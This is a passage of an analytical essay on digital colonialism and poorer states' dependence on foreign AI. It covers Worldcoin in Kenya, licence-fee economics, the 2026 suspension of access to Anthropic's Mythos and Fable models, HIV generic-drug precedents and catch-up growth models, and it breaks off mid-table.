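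André Gunder Frank went further in *Capitalism and Underdevelopment in Latin America* (1967). He claimed that trade with rich countries had made poor countries poor, by drawing wealth from villages to provincial towns, then to the capital, and then abroad. He noted that Latin American industry had grown fastest when wars and the Depression weakened its ties to Europe and the United States, and concluded that poor countries should break those ties. South Korea and Taiwan are hard to reconcile with this view, because they became rich while selling huge amounts to the United States and depending on it for defence.

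Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), thought that a dependent country could still grow, and that who benefited depended on the alliances foreign companies made with local businesses and officials. Cardoso later became president of Brazil, and in 1998 his government sold the state telephone company, partly to foreign buyers.

Kwet's view is closest to Frank's, since Kwet expects the dependence to continue until a political movement ends it. But Cardoso and Faletto explain more of what poorer states do with foreign technology, because their account allows that a minister or a telecoms owner in Nairobi can benefit from the dependence.

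### How to tell colonialism from a large supplier

Most of the world's airlines buy their large jets from Boeing or Airbus. They have little choice, the money mostly goes abroad, and American and European regulators write many of the safety rules. Hardly anyone calls this colonialism, so having a powerful foreign supplier can't be enough. The word fits better the more of these conditions hold:

- **No real alternative.** The country can't get something similar elsewhere, or do without it, at a bearable cost.
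- **Value flows out.** Foreigners take most of the gain, including from data or materials they hardly paid for.
- **Outsiders make the rules.** The country's own courts and parliament can't change the terms.
- **Coercion.** Someone threatens to withhold what people can't live without, or gets consent from people who were in no position to refuse.

Coercion should matter most in deciding whether the term "digital colonialism" fits. A government might freely accept a single foreign supplier, high prices and foreign standards because the product is worth it, but colonial subjects had no such choice.

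Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, gives people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans, which they can later use to prove online that they are human. It began collecting data in Kenya as early as May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. After its public launch in July 2023, it registered more than 350,000 Kenyans in a week, about a quarter of its customers worldwide. Each got tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, nearly half the monthly minimum wage of a labourer in Nairobi.

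Kenya suspended the project that August. On 5 May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, the High Court ruled Worldcoin's collection of biometric data unlawful and barred the company from gathering more. Worldcoin had not carried out the privacy assessment the law required, and the court held that people who gave their data for cryptocurrency had not validly consented. In January 2026 the data regulator announced that the company had deleted all the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans (Capital News, *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin*, 2026).

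Coercion is the only condition that nearly holds. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) accused Worldcoin of targeting vulnerable communities, and a payment worth half a month's pay is hard for a poor person to turn down. But Kenyans didn't depend on the product, and Kenyan law prevailed. Worldcoin was starting up in Rome when it finished deleting its Kenyan data, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. Kenya won partly because Worldcoin wanted Kenyans' iris scans and hoped to return for more.

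In September 2025 the United States announced that it would replace much of its health aid with agreements negotiated country by country. Kenya signed the first in December. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to increase its own health spending by $850 million. The deal also covered access to Kenyan health data. A week later the High Court in Nairobi suspended the transfer of personal data while it heard a challenge.

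American negotiators also wanted samples of dangerous germs. In February 2026 it emerged that Zimbabwe had walked away from talks on $367 million. Its government objected to handing over samples for years with no guarantee of getting any vaccines developed from them. Indonesia had earlier made the same complaint about bird flu. In early 2026, WHO members were negotiating a system that would trade samples for a share of vaccines. A country that had already promised its samples to the United States would have less to offer in that system.

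This case is the closest to colonialism. No other donor was ready to replace American money, and patients who lose their HIV drugs can die. The cuts of early 2025 had already shown what a freeze would do, so the American government didn't have to threaten anyone. But money flowed into Kenya, and the United States was offering a smaller gift, which most people would distinguish from taking something by force. Zimbabwe was able to refuse, though refusing was expensive.

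The Kenyan government also planned to sell data itself. Sakwa (2026), in *SHA Begins Nationwide Biometric Registration for Minors*, reported that following the American pact and these plans, Kenya's public health insurer had started registering the biometric data of children aged 7 to 17. Kenyan families may have as much to fear from their own government as from the American one.

The United States and China have rival programmes for exporting digital technology. The American AI Exports Program, set up under an executive order of July 2025, promotes complete packages of American chips, models, software and services. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. By July 2026 the US Commerce Department had received 78 applications, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China has been building 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres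 and "smart city" systems abroad since 2015 through its Digital Silk Road.

Most buyers have an alternative as long as both powers are selling, and neither programme in itself forces anyone to buy. But *AI's Political Impact* warns that if a country takes its chips from one power and its cloud from the other, the parts may not work together or the two sets of rules may conflict. Countries may therefore have a real choice only before their first big purchase. Both powers also hope to make their own standards global, so outsiders could gain control of the rules after countries have bought in. For now this looks like ordinary trade with two aggressive suppliers, but that would change if one of them dropped out.

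### Exploitation or neglect

In Kenya and Zimbabwe, foreigners wanted something that local people had. The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists was nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. She was thinking of places with far more workers than anyone would hire.

Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence. They call people economically invisible if AI systems can't reliably check their identity, transactions, work or creditworthiness. Suppose lenders and insurers leave their decisions to such systems, which favour people with good records. A woman who sells tomatoes for cash in Lagos has no records, so she can't get a loan. Without the loan, her business stays small and unrecorded, and the next lender turns her down too. All this could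 happen long before robots can do her job.

In Lechuga López and Lara's worst case, rich regions no longer need the labour, markets or political support of most of the Global South. Colonial empires needed people, but an automated economy might need only land and minerals, with hardly any local help to extract them. Lechuga López and Lara think a milder version is more likely, in which today's inequalities deepen without any clear break. They also expect exclusion to follow class more than nationality, so a banker in Lagos would stay connected while a tomato seller in the same city would be excluded.

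The paper doesn't test this mechanism, and some evidence points the other way. Since 2012 the Kenyan service M-Shwari has lent money to people with no credit history by assessing how they use their phones and mobile money. Better AI might find useful information about almost anyone. But that would mean collecting far more data about poor people, which Couldry and Mejias object to. A data law strict enough to stop foreign companies from collecting the details of the tomato seller's life could also keep her invisible to services like M-Shwari.

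Exploitation is a more realistic fear than neglect at present, because AI companies still want labelled data, health records and new customers. It would remain realistic for minerals and electricity while the countries that control superintelligence were building as fast as they could. Neglect becomes the greater danger for people once superintelligence and good robots can replace them, although others may still want the minerals under their land.

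Colonial powers sometimes both exploited a territory and abandoned its people. Britain took over the coast of Somaliland in the 1880s largely to secure meat for its garrison in Aden. In 1910 it pulled its forces back to the coastal towns to save money, but kept the ports. By common estimates, about a third of the men in the territory died in the fighting and famine of those years.

A government needs different defences against exploitation and neglect. It can resist exploitation by refusing, as Kenya did with Worldcoin, but refusing doesn't help against neglect, because nobody is asking for anything. A neglected country would need a claim that held even when it had nothing others wanted, such as shares in the companies that own superintelligence or a treaty right to use it. It would have to get that claim while it still had something to trade, so a state that uses all its leverage to resist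 exploitation now may have no protection against neglect later.

### Objections to the comparison

Slobodian thinks the word "empire" is better for expressing shock than for explaining anything. Historians use it for large states that rule different peoples on unequal terms, and most such states are gone. People under colonial rule almost always knew it, but people often don't know that companies collect their data until someone tells them. Empires also traded and relied on local middlemen, known as compradors, whereas critics of technology companies tend to describe only plunder.

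The point about middlemen strengthens the comparison more than it weakens it, since Kenya's data plans suggest that digital compradors exist. Slobodian also observes that more than half of Americans own technology shares, directly or through pensions and funds, so they profit from the companies that collect their data. That is a good reply to Couldry and Mejias about the teacher in Ohio, but it doesn't apply to most people in Malawi, who have no pension fund.

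Governments also use the term for their own purposes. A column in Global Times accuses the United States of "digital colonialism 3.0" and recommends Chinese initiatives as the alternative, but doesn't mention the Digital Silk Road or China's controls on rare earths. Kwet also plays down China, arguing that most of its technology companies dominate only their home market. But Huawei built much of Africa's mobile infrastructure, so a theory about who owns the network should apply to it too. These omissions don't refute the column's criticism of American power, and the World Bank shares some of its worries.

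The objection that users gain is harder to dismiss. Facebook's Free Basics service offered people in poorer countries free access to a small set of websites, including Facebook. India's telecoms regulator effectively banned it in February 2016 for favouring some sites over others. Marc Andreessen, an American investor on Facebook's board, responded that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India for decades, and apologised after an uproar. He had a point about the harm, because the ban took a free service away from people with very little. But that September the Indian company Jio launched a network with free data, and data prices fell sharply. India could refuse Free Basics because its market was big enough to attract another provider.

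Jio would not have done the same for Malawi. A small country that rejects a useful service because it looks colonial may go without, and its people can reasonably ask whether upholding the principle was worth the loss.

### Building AI at home

The usual proposal for escaping digital colonialism is AI sovereignty, meaning that a country owns or controls the main things its AI depends on. Governments pursue it by building data centres, subsidising local models and chips, and requiring companies to keep data inside the country. *AI’s Political Impact* gives three reasons why this often fails in developing countries:

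1. It rarely makes a country self-sufficient. A foreign cloud company may have to obey its home country's laws even when its servers are in Ghana, and a national data centre still runs on imported chips and software. New chipmakers struggle to match the low costs of established ones.
2. It makes the government pay for local opposition. A government that has promised a national data centre can't move it abroad when residents object, as a private developer can, so it has to press on or absorb the loss.
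3. It wastes the savings that come from scale. If forty countries each build their own systems, all forty pay more, and the big foreign firms go on selling to them. The chapter calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The money could also do more good elsewhere. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) cites a suggestion that countries will spend about $1.3 trillion on their own AI by 2030. Connecting everyone to the internet by then would cost $2.6 to $2.8 trillion. Only 23% of people in low-income countries are online, so a national language model is a strange priority for their governments.

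*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) relays warnings that AI products sold as "sovereign" can hide continued reliance on American suppliers. A ministry that buys one may still end up using a foreign company's system.

Defenders of self-reliance often want something more modest. *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, a commentary republished by the vaccine alliance Gavi, advises poorer countries not to chase the largest models or build supercomputers. It recommends that they make smaller models for local needs and share computing power, with some countries hosting data centres and others running smaller sites. Sharing answers much of the objection about scale, at least if the countries can agree on which of them will host the data centres.

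A cheaper foreign model may also handle some things poorly. South Korea encountered this problem when GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. A poorer state with a border dispute could have the same complaint and much less chance of getting the answer changed.

*Resistance Technologies* (2025), which is sympathetic to the charge of digital colonialism, concedes that most of the Global South has almost no chance of competing with American companies in hardware and software. It favours teaching students to build their own tools. The World Bank prefers a middle path that includes using several suppliers, adopting open-weight models, helping to write standards and bargaining in groups. The two camps are closer than their language suggests, and disagree mostly about how much public money to spend on local capacity.

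Independent testing of AI models may be the best value for money. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million programme of grants, model credits and technical help for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) warns that this could add a new kind of dependence, and recommends paying for independent tests that work on any company's model. A health ministry with such tests could check whether a rival's system diagnosed malaria as well as its current one, and switch if it did. This would make the ministry less dependent on any one supplier, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre.

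None of these measures would give a poorer state its own superintelligence. A good Zulu speech model would keep a clinic running if a foreign supplier left, but it wouldn't discover new drugs or plan an economy. Modest self-reliance does much more to protect what a country already has than to help it catch up with the owners of the best systems.

Brazil has tried building its own technology twice, with opposite results. A 1984 law kept most foreign small computers out of the country so that Brazilian firms could make them. Brazilians paid far more for worse machines, the United States threatened trade sanctions, and the protection ended in the early 1990s. In 2020 Brazil's central bank launched Pix, a free instant payment system that most adults now use. Pix succeeded partly because it needed no scarce hardware and Brazil could spread its cost across more than 200 million people. An AI programme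 that depended on advanced chips would therefore be closer to the failure of the 1980s. Pix also drew pressure from the United States, which opened a trade investigation into Brazil in July 2025, partly over whether the government unfairly favoured its own payment system.

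## Licence terms and the power to cut off access

A poorer state that can't build superintelligence would have to rent it. The owner would probably keep the model on its own servers and sell access over the internet, as AI companies do now with their best systems. The state would never hold a copy, so it would depend heavily on the licence's terms and on who could end the licence.

### What a licence covers

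A licence to use AI covers the price, the permitted uses, the buyer's data and the conditions under which the seller can stop the service. The other terms can matter as much as the price, which buyers tend to examine most closely.

Since September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned firms, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned copper mine in Zambia therefore can't license Claude at any price. Anthropic also keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to help catch misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A hospital in a country that bans storing patient records abroad could not legally use the model on those records.

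A buyer can lose access for reasons it didn't expect. In July 2025 Microsoft cut the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy off from its own email and documents. The European Union had just put sanctions on Nayara because the Russian company Rosneft owned nearly half of it. Nayara had paid for the service and broken no Indian law. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs stopped releasing satellite pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone because the White House asked it to. If a Latin American country ran its ports, power grid and soya exports on a foreign AI platform, a diplomatic row could hold up its food shipments, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026).

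A licence is extractive if the seller takes most of the buyer's gain, whether in money or in concessions such as data, minerals or political support. The gain is the improvement over the buyer's best alternative, and it limits how much the seller can demand.

### How much a seller can charge

Suppose the best system is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and a free open-weight model is worth $7 billion after running costs. The country will pay at most $3 billion for the best system, because at any higher price it would do better with the free one. If the open model is worth only $2 billion, a sole seller can charge up to $8 billion:

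highest fee = value of the best system − value of the best alternative

At the highest fee, the country is exactly as well off as if the seller didn't exist. It keeps $7 billion if an open model is available, even though it doesn't use that model, and $2 billion if none is. Both licences are extractive, because they take all of the country's gain, so the seller's share of the gain is a poor guide to how badly off the country is.

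The actual fee could be lower. Suppose it costs the seller $0.5 billion to serve the country, and the two sides split the remaining surplus equally, as in Nash's bargaining solution. The fee is then $1.75 billion with the good open model and $4.25 billion with the poor one. But a seller with 150 customers has a reason not to haggle, since the other 149 would ask for the same discount.

A rival seller helps the buyer much more. If two companies offer equally good systems, they will undercut each other until the fee is close to what it costs to serve the country. If one system is a little better, its seller can still charge extra for the difference.

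| Best alternative | Highest fee | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Free open model worth $2 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Free open model worth $7 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Rival system worth $9 billion that costs $0.5 billion to provide | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Equally good rival system that costs $0.5 billion to provide | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |

These figures are based on a low cost of serving a country. If computing power is scarce, however, the true cost is whatever the same chips could earn elsewhere. If American banks would pay $11 billion for the computing power that a poorer country needs to gain $10 billion, no price suits both the country and the seller. Leicht lists a shortage of computing power among the pressures on AI companies to put American buyers first, along with misuse and the risk that customers will copy the model. Such a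 country faces neglect rather than exploitation, because nobody offers it a licence.

A seller also needs to know what its system is worth to each buyer. AI companies mostly publish one price list, with exceptions for big customers. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to give US government partners a 40% discount, according to its *Partnerships* page. Charging different buyers different prices can help poorer countries, which couldn't afford a price set for Americans. But it lets a sole seller charge each country the most it would pay, and superintelligence would presumably be good at working out that amount.

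The fee can also rise after the country signs. Suppose its ministries have spent ten years building their work around the system and have laid off the people who used to do it. If going back to the open model would now cost $4 billion in disruption, that alternative is worth $3 billion instead of $7 billion, and the highest fee the country would accept rises from $3 billion to $7 billion. A low first price is therefore weak evidence of a good deal. A long contract at a fixed price would help if somebody could enforce it.

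### Paying in minerals, data or votes

A government short of dollars might pay in minerals or UN votes instead. At $50,000 a tonne, a $3 billion fee would take 60,000 tonnes of cobalt, more than 60% of Congo's annual export quota. An $8 billion fee would exceed the quota. Votes would cover very little of either fee, since even a Security Council seat has brought in only about $16 million a year in extra American aid.

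Payment in kind can be a good deal for the buyer. A concession that costs a government almost nothing but is worth $20 million to Washington is a cheap way to pay $20 million. But concessions are hard to value and easy to hide from a parliament. They can also use up the country's leverage over the next contract, because a government that has promised its cobalt for twenty years can't threaten to withhold it in year five.

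The United States has already sought concessions of this kind from Britain, a much stronger country. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Washington used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions. In December 2025 Washington paused a technology pact with Britain, and news reports linked the pause to British food standards and the country's tax on digital services. Chatham House warns that countries that align with an AI superpower may have to adopt its standards and values, and may have few options if its priorities change. Its analysts still think alignment can be the most rational choice for states with limited technical capacity, which include most poorer states.

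Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in the AI companies and use AI widely, so that the companies would lose more by cutting them off. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects this kind of deal for Europe, arguing that it would lead to further capture by American firms.

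Wide use is an especially doubtful strategy for a small, poor country. India accounts for 5.8% of Anthropic's customers, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*, so Anthropic would notice losing India. It would hardly notice losing Malawi, but the more Malawi relied on the system, the more a cut-off would hurt it.

### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. Most were based in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*, while Leicht writes that the group included no foreign firms or governments. News reports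 named no early partners from poorer states. Leicht adds that when Anthropic told US officials it wanted to include more organisations, they objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It didn't publish a list of countries, but the Financial Times named Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, eight European countries and India, the only poorer state among them. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that only a small number of unnamed Indian organisations would get the model.

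Anthropic's way of choosing partners favoured large countries and multinational companies. NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Only four African countries have that many inhabitants, so a national power company almost anywhere in Africa would have served too few people to reach that figure. This was a sensible way to protect the most people with a scarce and dangerous tool. Poorer countries also benefited indirectly, because the new partners included the payments network Swift, which their banks use, but they couldn't use the model to check their own systems.

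Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the general public, alongside Mythos 5 for selected users. On 12 June, it received an order from the US government to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

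The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the cause was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the warning had come from Amazon.

Nobody in a poorer state could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The few Indian organisations with access to the original Mythos Preview may also have lost it. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but later accounts describe it as ending all foreign access to Mythos.

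Americans got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", which were about 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, but it later dropped that restriction too.

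In return for the reversal, Anthropic promised to work with the US government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes these promises from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter also removed the need for an export licence, but it didn't require Anthropic to serve any particular country and wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from imposing new controls. Leicht reports that a separate executive order gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release.

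Poorer states had no part in the dispute, which was between the American government and an American company. The two settled it without any concession to or from Kenya or Bangladesh. A cut-off like this is harder to guard against than a punishment, because a government that did not provoke it cannot avert it by changing its behaviour.

Foreigners had some protection because Anthropic couldn't easily separate them from Americans. Shutting them out meant shutting out Anthropic's best customers as well, which made the order hard to keep in place. That protection may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls that identify their users' nationality. Such controls would let Washington cut off foreigners without disrupting Americans' access, so a future order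 would be much easier to keep in place.

### How far behind the free models are

Some customers switched to Chinese open-weight models during the June shutdown. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reported that the American start-up Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. These customers evidently had an alternative that was nearly as useful to them as Claude. They may not be typical, since the users who lose least by switching are the quickest to switch.

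The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best systems and the best cheap or open alternative. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That average may understate the gap for the most restricted capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos in 6 to 12 months, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*. But that forecast covered closed rivals as well as open ones, and Anthropic had an interest in appearing to be well ahead. Stanford's figure of a 2.7% American lead over China in March 2026 is also a poor measure of the premium, because the best Chinese model isn't necessarily open.

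A lag in months also says little about value unless one knows how quickly AI is improving. If the usefulness of the best system doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind is worth this fraction of it:

2^(−L / D)

If usefulness doubles every year, an open model six months behind the best system is worth about 71% as much. If the best system is worth $10 billion, a sole seller can charge the difference, $2.9 billion. If usefulness doubles every three months, the same lag leaves the open model worth only 25% as much, and the seller can charge $7.5 billion. Fast progress can therefore make a country much more dependent on the seller even if open developers don't fall any further behind. Real usefulness won't grow this regularly, and it will vary by task. A six-month-old model may be good enough to translate school textbooks but unable to stop a cyberattack by a newer model.

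All this depends on someone continuing to publish good models. Leicht thinks Chinese firms seem to be abandoning open release, perhaps to close the gap with their American rivals, but he gives no data. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, though it kept its largest model of September 2025 closed. In August 2026 DeepSeek still offered open models, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T. Chinese developers have therefore not stopped publishing, but they do it because open models win users for a company that is behind. A company that took the lead would have less reason to publish its best models. The Chinese government could also forbid publication for the same security reasons that led the US government to restrict Mythos.

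Nobody can take back a downloaded model, so a poorer state would keep any model it already had. It would still need enough chips to run the model, and Africa and Latin America have very few.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends that middle powers together build enough capacity to credibly threaten to switch to open models, which would force the superpowers to offer better terms. In the licence-fee model, this is right as long as the open model is good. Threatening to switch to a system worth a quarter as much as the superpowers' would give middle powers little leverage.

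### Four possible worlds

A Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

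The paper is about middle powers, but its four worlds are also useful for analysing poorer states, which would do worse than middle powers in all four, for different reasons in each.

Poorer states do best in Adopt for Advantage, where good models are cheap, nobody gains much by cutting anyone off, and governments have years to learn how to use the models. The main obstacles are inadequate electricity, internet connections and schools. These are serious in Malawi, but a foreign AI company has little power over them.

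In Transform or Die, poorer states can still get good AI, but they have to change quickly. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* argues that if progress is fast and copying is easy, small states can rapidly adopt frontier capabilities, and that their success depends on how nimble their institutions are. Some small states might do very well. Most poorer states, though, have slow bureaucracies and many citizens who are offline, and generous licence terms wouldn't change that. Even with such a licence, the Philippines could lose its call centres before it had built anything to replace them.

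Tiered Access would give friends of the controlling power better systems than everyone else. The United States has already designed a similar scheme for chips, under a rule President Joe Biden issued shortly before leaving office that sorted more than 100 countries into tiers. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, after complaints from chipmakers and foreign governments, including the European Commission. India is among the countries with Mythos, which suggests that it could bargain for a good tier. Smaller countries would have less to offer, but slow progress would at least give them time to find a patron.

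Chokepoint World is the worst scenario for poorer states and the closest to superintelligence with a sole owner. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a world where one company, or a small group of them, has systems that others can't copy and has learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The United States then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself. The motive would be strongest if officials thought AI could decide a war. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a great power with this view would closely guard its systems even from third parties.

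Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to find a position in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. They think this would help in almost every future, and most of all if a few nations control superintelligence. South Korea can do this with its memory chips. Most poorer states can't, because few of them make anything that AI developers can't buy elsewhere.

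The four worlds aren't equally likely. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that if progress comes mainly from using more computing power, it could be fast and also favour the country with the most chips. That would make the chance of Chokepoint World higher than one in four. By contrast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads. The disagreement is about whether a country can use money and chips to stay ahead of clever imitators, and it matters more to poorer states than any licence clause they could negotiate.

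### The precedent of HIV medicines

Poorer countries have depended on a few sellers for a life-saving product before. In 2000 the brand-name companies charged more than $10,000 for a year of combination treatment for HIV. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Within months the brand-name companies had cut their price for poor countries to about $700. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries, was paying less than $45 for a year of a better treatment.

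The licence-fee model predicts this result. Cipla's pills gave buyers an equally good alternative, so the price fell towards the cost of production, even for some buyers who stayed with the original brands.

Cipla could make the pills because India didn't then grant patents on medicines themselves. The TRIPS agreement, which has bound members of the World Trade Organization since 1995, requires them to grant 20-year patents, but it gave India until 2005 to extend them to medicines. TRIPS also lets governments issue compulsory licences, which allow someone to make or import a patented product without the owner's consent in return for a reasonable payment. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues counted 100 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used or considered using such licences or similar powers, mostly for HIV medicines.

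Threatening to break a patent was often enough to get a lower price. In August 2001 Brazil announced that it would break the Swiss company Roche's patent on the HIV drug nelfinavir, and within days Roche cut the price by 40%. In 2007 Brazil did break the American company Merck's patent on another HIV drug, efavirenz, which Merck was selling for $1.59 a pill. Brazil turned down an offer of $1.10 and imported an Indian version for about 45 cents.

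Companies could retaliate, though. After Thailand issued a compulsory licence for an HIV drug made by the American company Abbott in January 2007, Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there. Abbott could withhold new drugs even though Thailand could still get the one it had licensed.

A hosted model would be much harder to license against its owner's will. A patent has to explain how to make the invention, and a chemist can analyse a pill, but the trained parameters of a closed model are a secret file on the owner's servers. A judge in Brasília can allow Brazilians to use the file, but she can't make a company in California send it. The company could also respond as Abbott did by withholding its next product, and it could withdraw the one people were already using.

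A legal right to copy a technology is of little use without the know-how, as COVID-19 vaccines showed. In October 2020 the American company Moderna promised not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic. But it didn't share its methods, so the South African company Afrigen had to work them out with help from the World Health Organization. By early 2022, more than a year after people in rich countries had begun getting the vaccine, Afrigen had made only laboratory quantities. An AI model that improved every few months would be out of date long before anyone had finished recreating it.

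Even a country that obtained a copy of a superintelligent model might be unable to run it. Rwanda had a similar problem with HIV pills because it had no factory that could make them. In 2007 it used a special TRIPS procedure to order generics from Canada, and the first shipment took more than a year to arrive. No other country has completed an import under that procedure. A poorer state with the right to copy a superintelligent model would need somebody else's data centre, whose owner might be subject to the government that had restricted the model.

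Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is the closest AI equivalent to analysing a pill in order to copy it. A country could in principle pass a law that let its companies distil a foreign model, but they would need access to the model, which the seller could cut off. The copy would also usually be weaker than the original, whereas a generic pill works as well as the brand.

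TRIPS would be more useful for the things superintelligence invents. If a model in California designed a drug that cured tuberculosis, a factory in Hyderabad could still copy the molecule. The least developed countries don't have to enforce patents on medicines until 2033, and other poorer states could issue compulsory licences. The same would hold for a better battery or a hardier kind of maize, as long as the owner sold the product itself and didn't keep the method secret.

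## Whether the dependence would be permanent

The claim that superintelligence would leave poorer countries permanently dependent combines three separate predictions:

1. The income gap between poorer countries and the controlling powers would widen for a time.
2. The gap would never close.
3. Poorer states would never regain bargaining power.

The economic gap between the leading countries and the rest will widen for a time if AI speeds up growth in the leading countries first. The gap will be permanent only if something also stops latecomers from later growing faster than the leaders, as South Korea and China did in the twentieth century. A permanent loss of bargaining power is harder to establish, because a country could regain some in many ways. It might find a newly valuable mineral, a rival power might start selling AI, or the controlling power might get a new government. The loss would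 be permanent only if nothing of this kind ever restored any of the country's bargaining power.

Income is also a poor guide to bargaining power, since North Korea has more leverage than Monaco despite being far poorer. A permanent income gap therefore wouldn't prove that poorer states had lost their leverage for good, and catching up wouldn't necessarily restore it.

### What a ten-year delay would cost

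In 1800 Britain's output per head was about five times Mali's. It is now about 25 times Mali's, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The 1800 figure is rough because there is no direct estimate for Mali before 1950. The Industrial Revolution eventually benefited Mali, but so slowly that the country fell further behind Britain.

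Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expects AI to do something similar. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) describes the model behind this forecast. The model treats an economy as a list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Firms give a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, their share of tasks rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. Growth speeds up during this shift because a firm can build machines much faster than a country can raise workers.

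Latham-Proença's main scenario assumes that the leading countries take 15 years to automate everything and that poorer countries follow the same curve 10 years later. It also assumes that growth in the leading countries rises from 2% a year to 18% once machines do every task. Under these assumptions, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is, by year 25, about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag.

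The income gap grows in this scenario even though the lag never gets longer. If one country is ten years behind another on the same path, its income today is what the leader's was ten years ago. At 2% growth, the leader is therefore 1.02^10, or about 1.2, times as rich as the follower. At 18% growth, it is 1.18^10, or about 5.2, times as rich. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists thirty seconds apart, who get further apart in metres when they speed up downhill.

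The model measures the cost of the delay by comparing poorer countries with themselves. If AI eventually adds B to their yearly growth and reaches them D years late, the delay divides their income by

e^(B × D)

With B at 0.16 and D at 10, that is e^1.6, or 4.95. This is slightly below 5.2 because it includes only the growth that AI adds, and that growth is compounded continuously. The full gap takes 25 years to open, since the late adopters don't finish their takeoff until then.

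Poorer countries in the scenario still do very well by today's standards. The model's equations imply that their average income would rise roughly fivefold in those 25 years, from $4,200 to about $22,000, compared with about $108,000 without the delay.

The result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up growth:

| Scenario | Growth in leading countries after the takeoff | Cost of a ten-year delay (income divided by) |
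|---|---|---|
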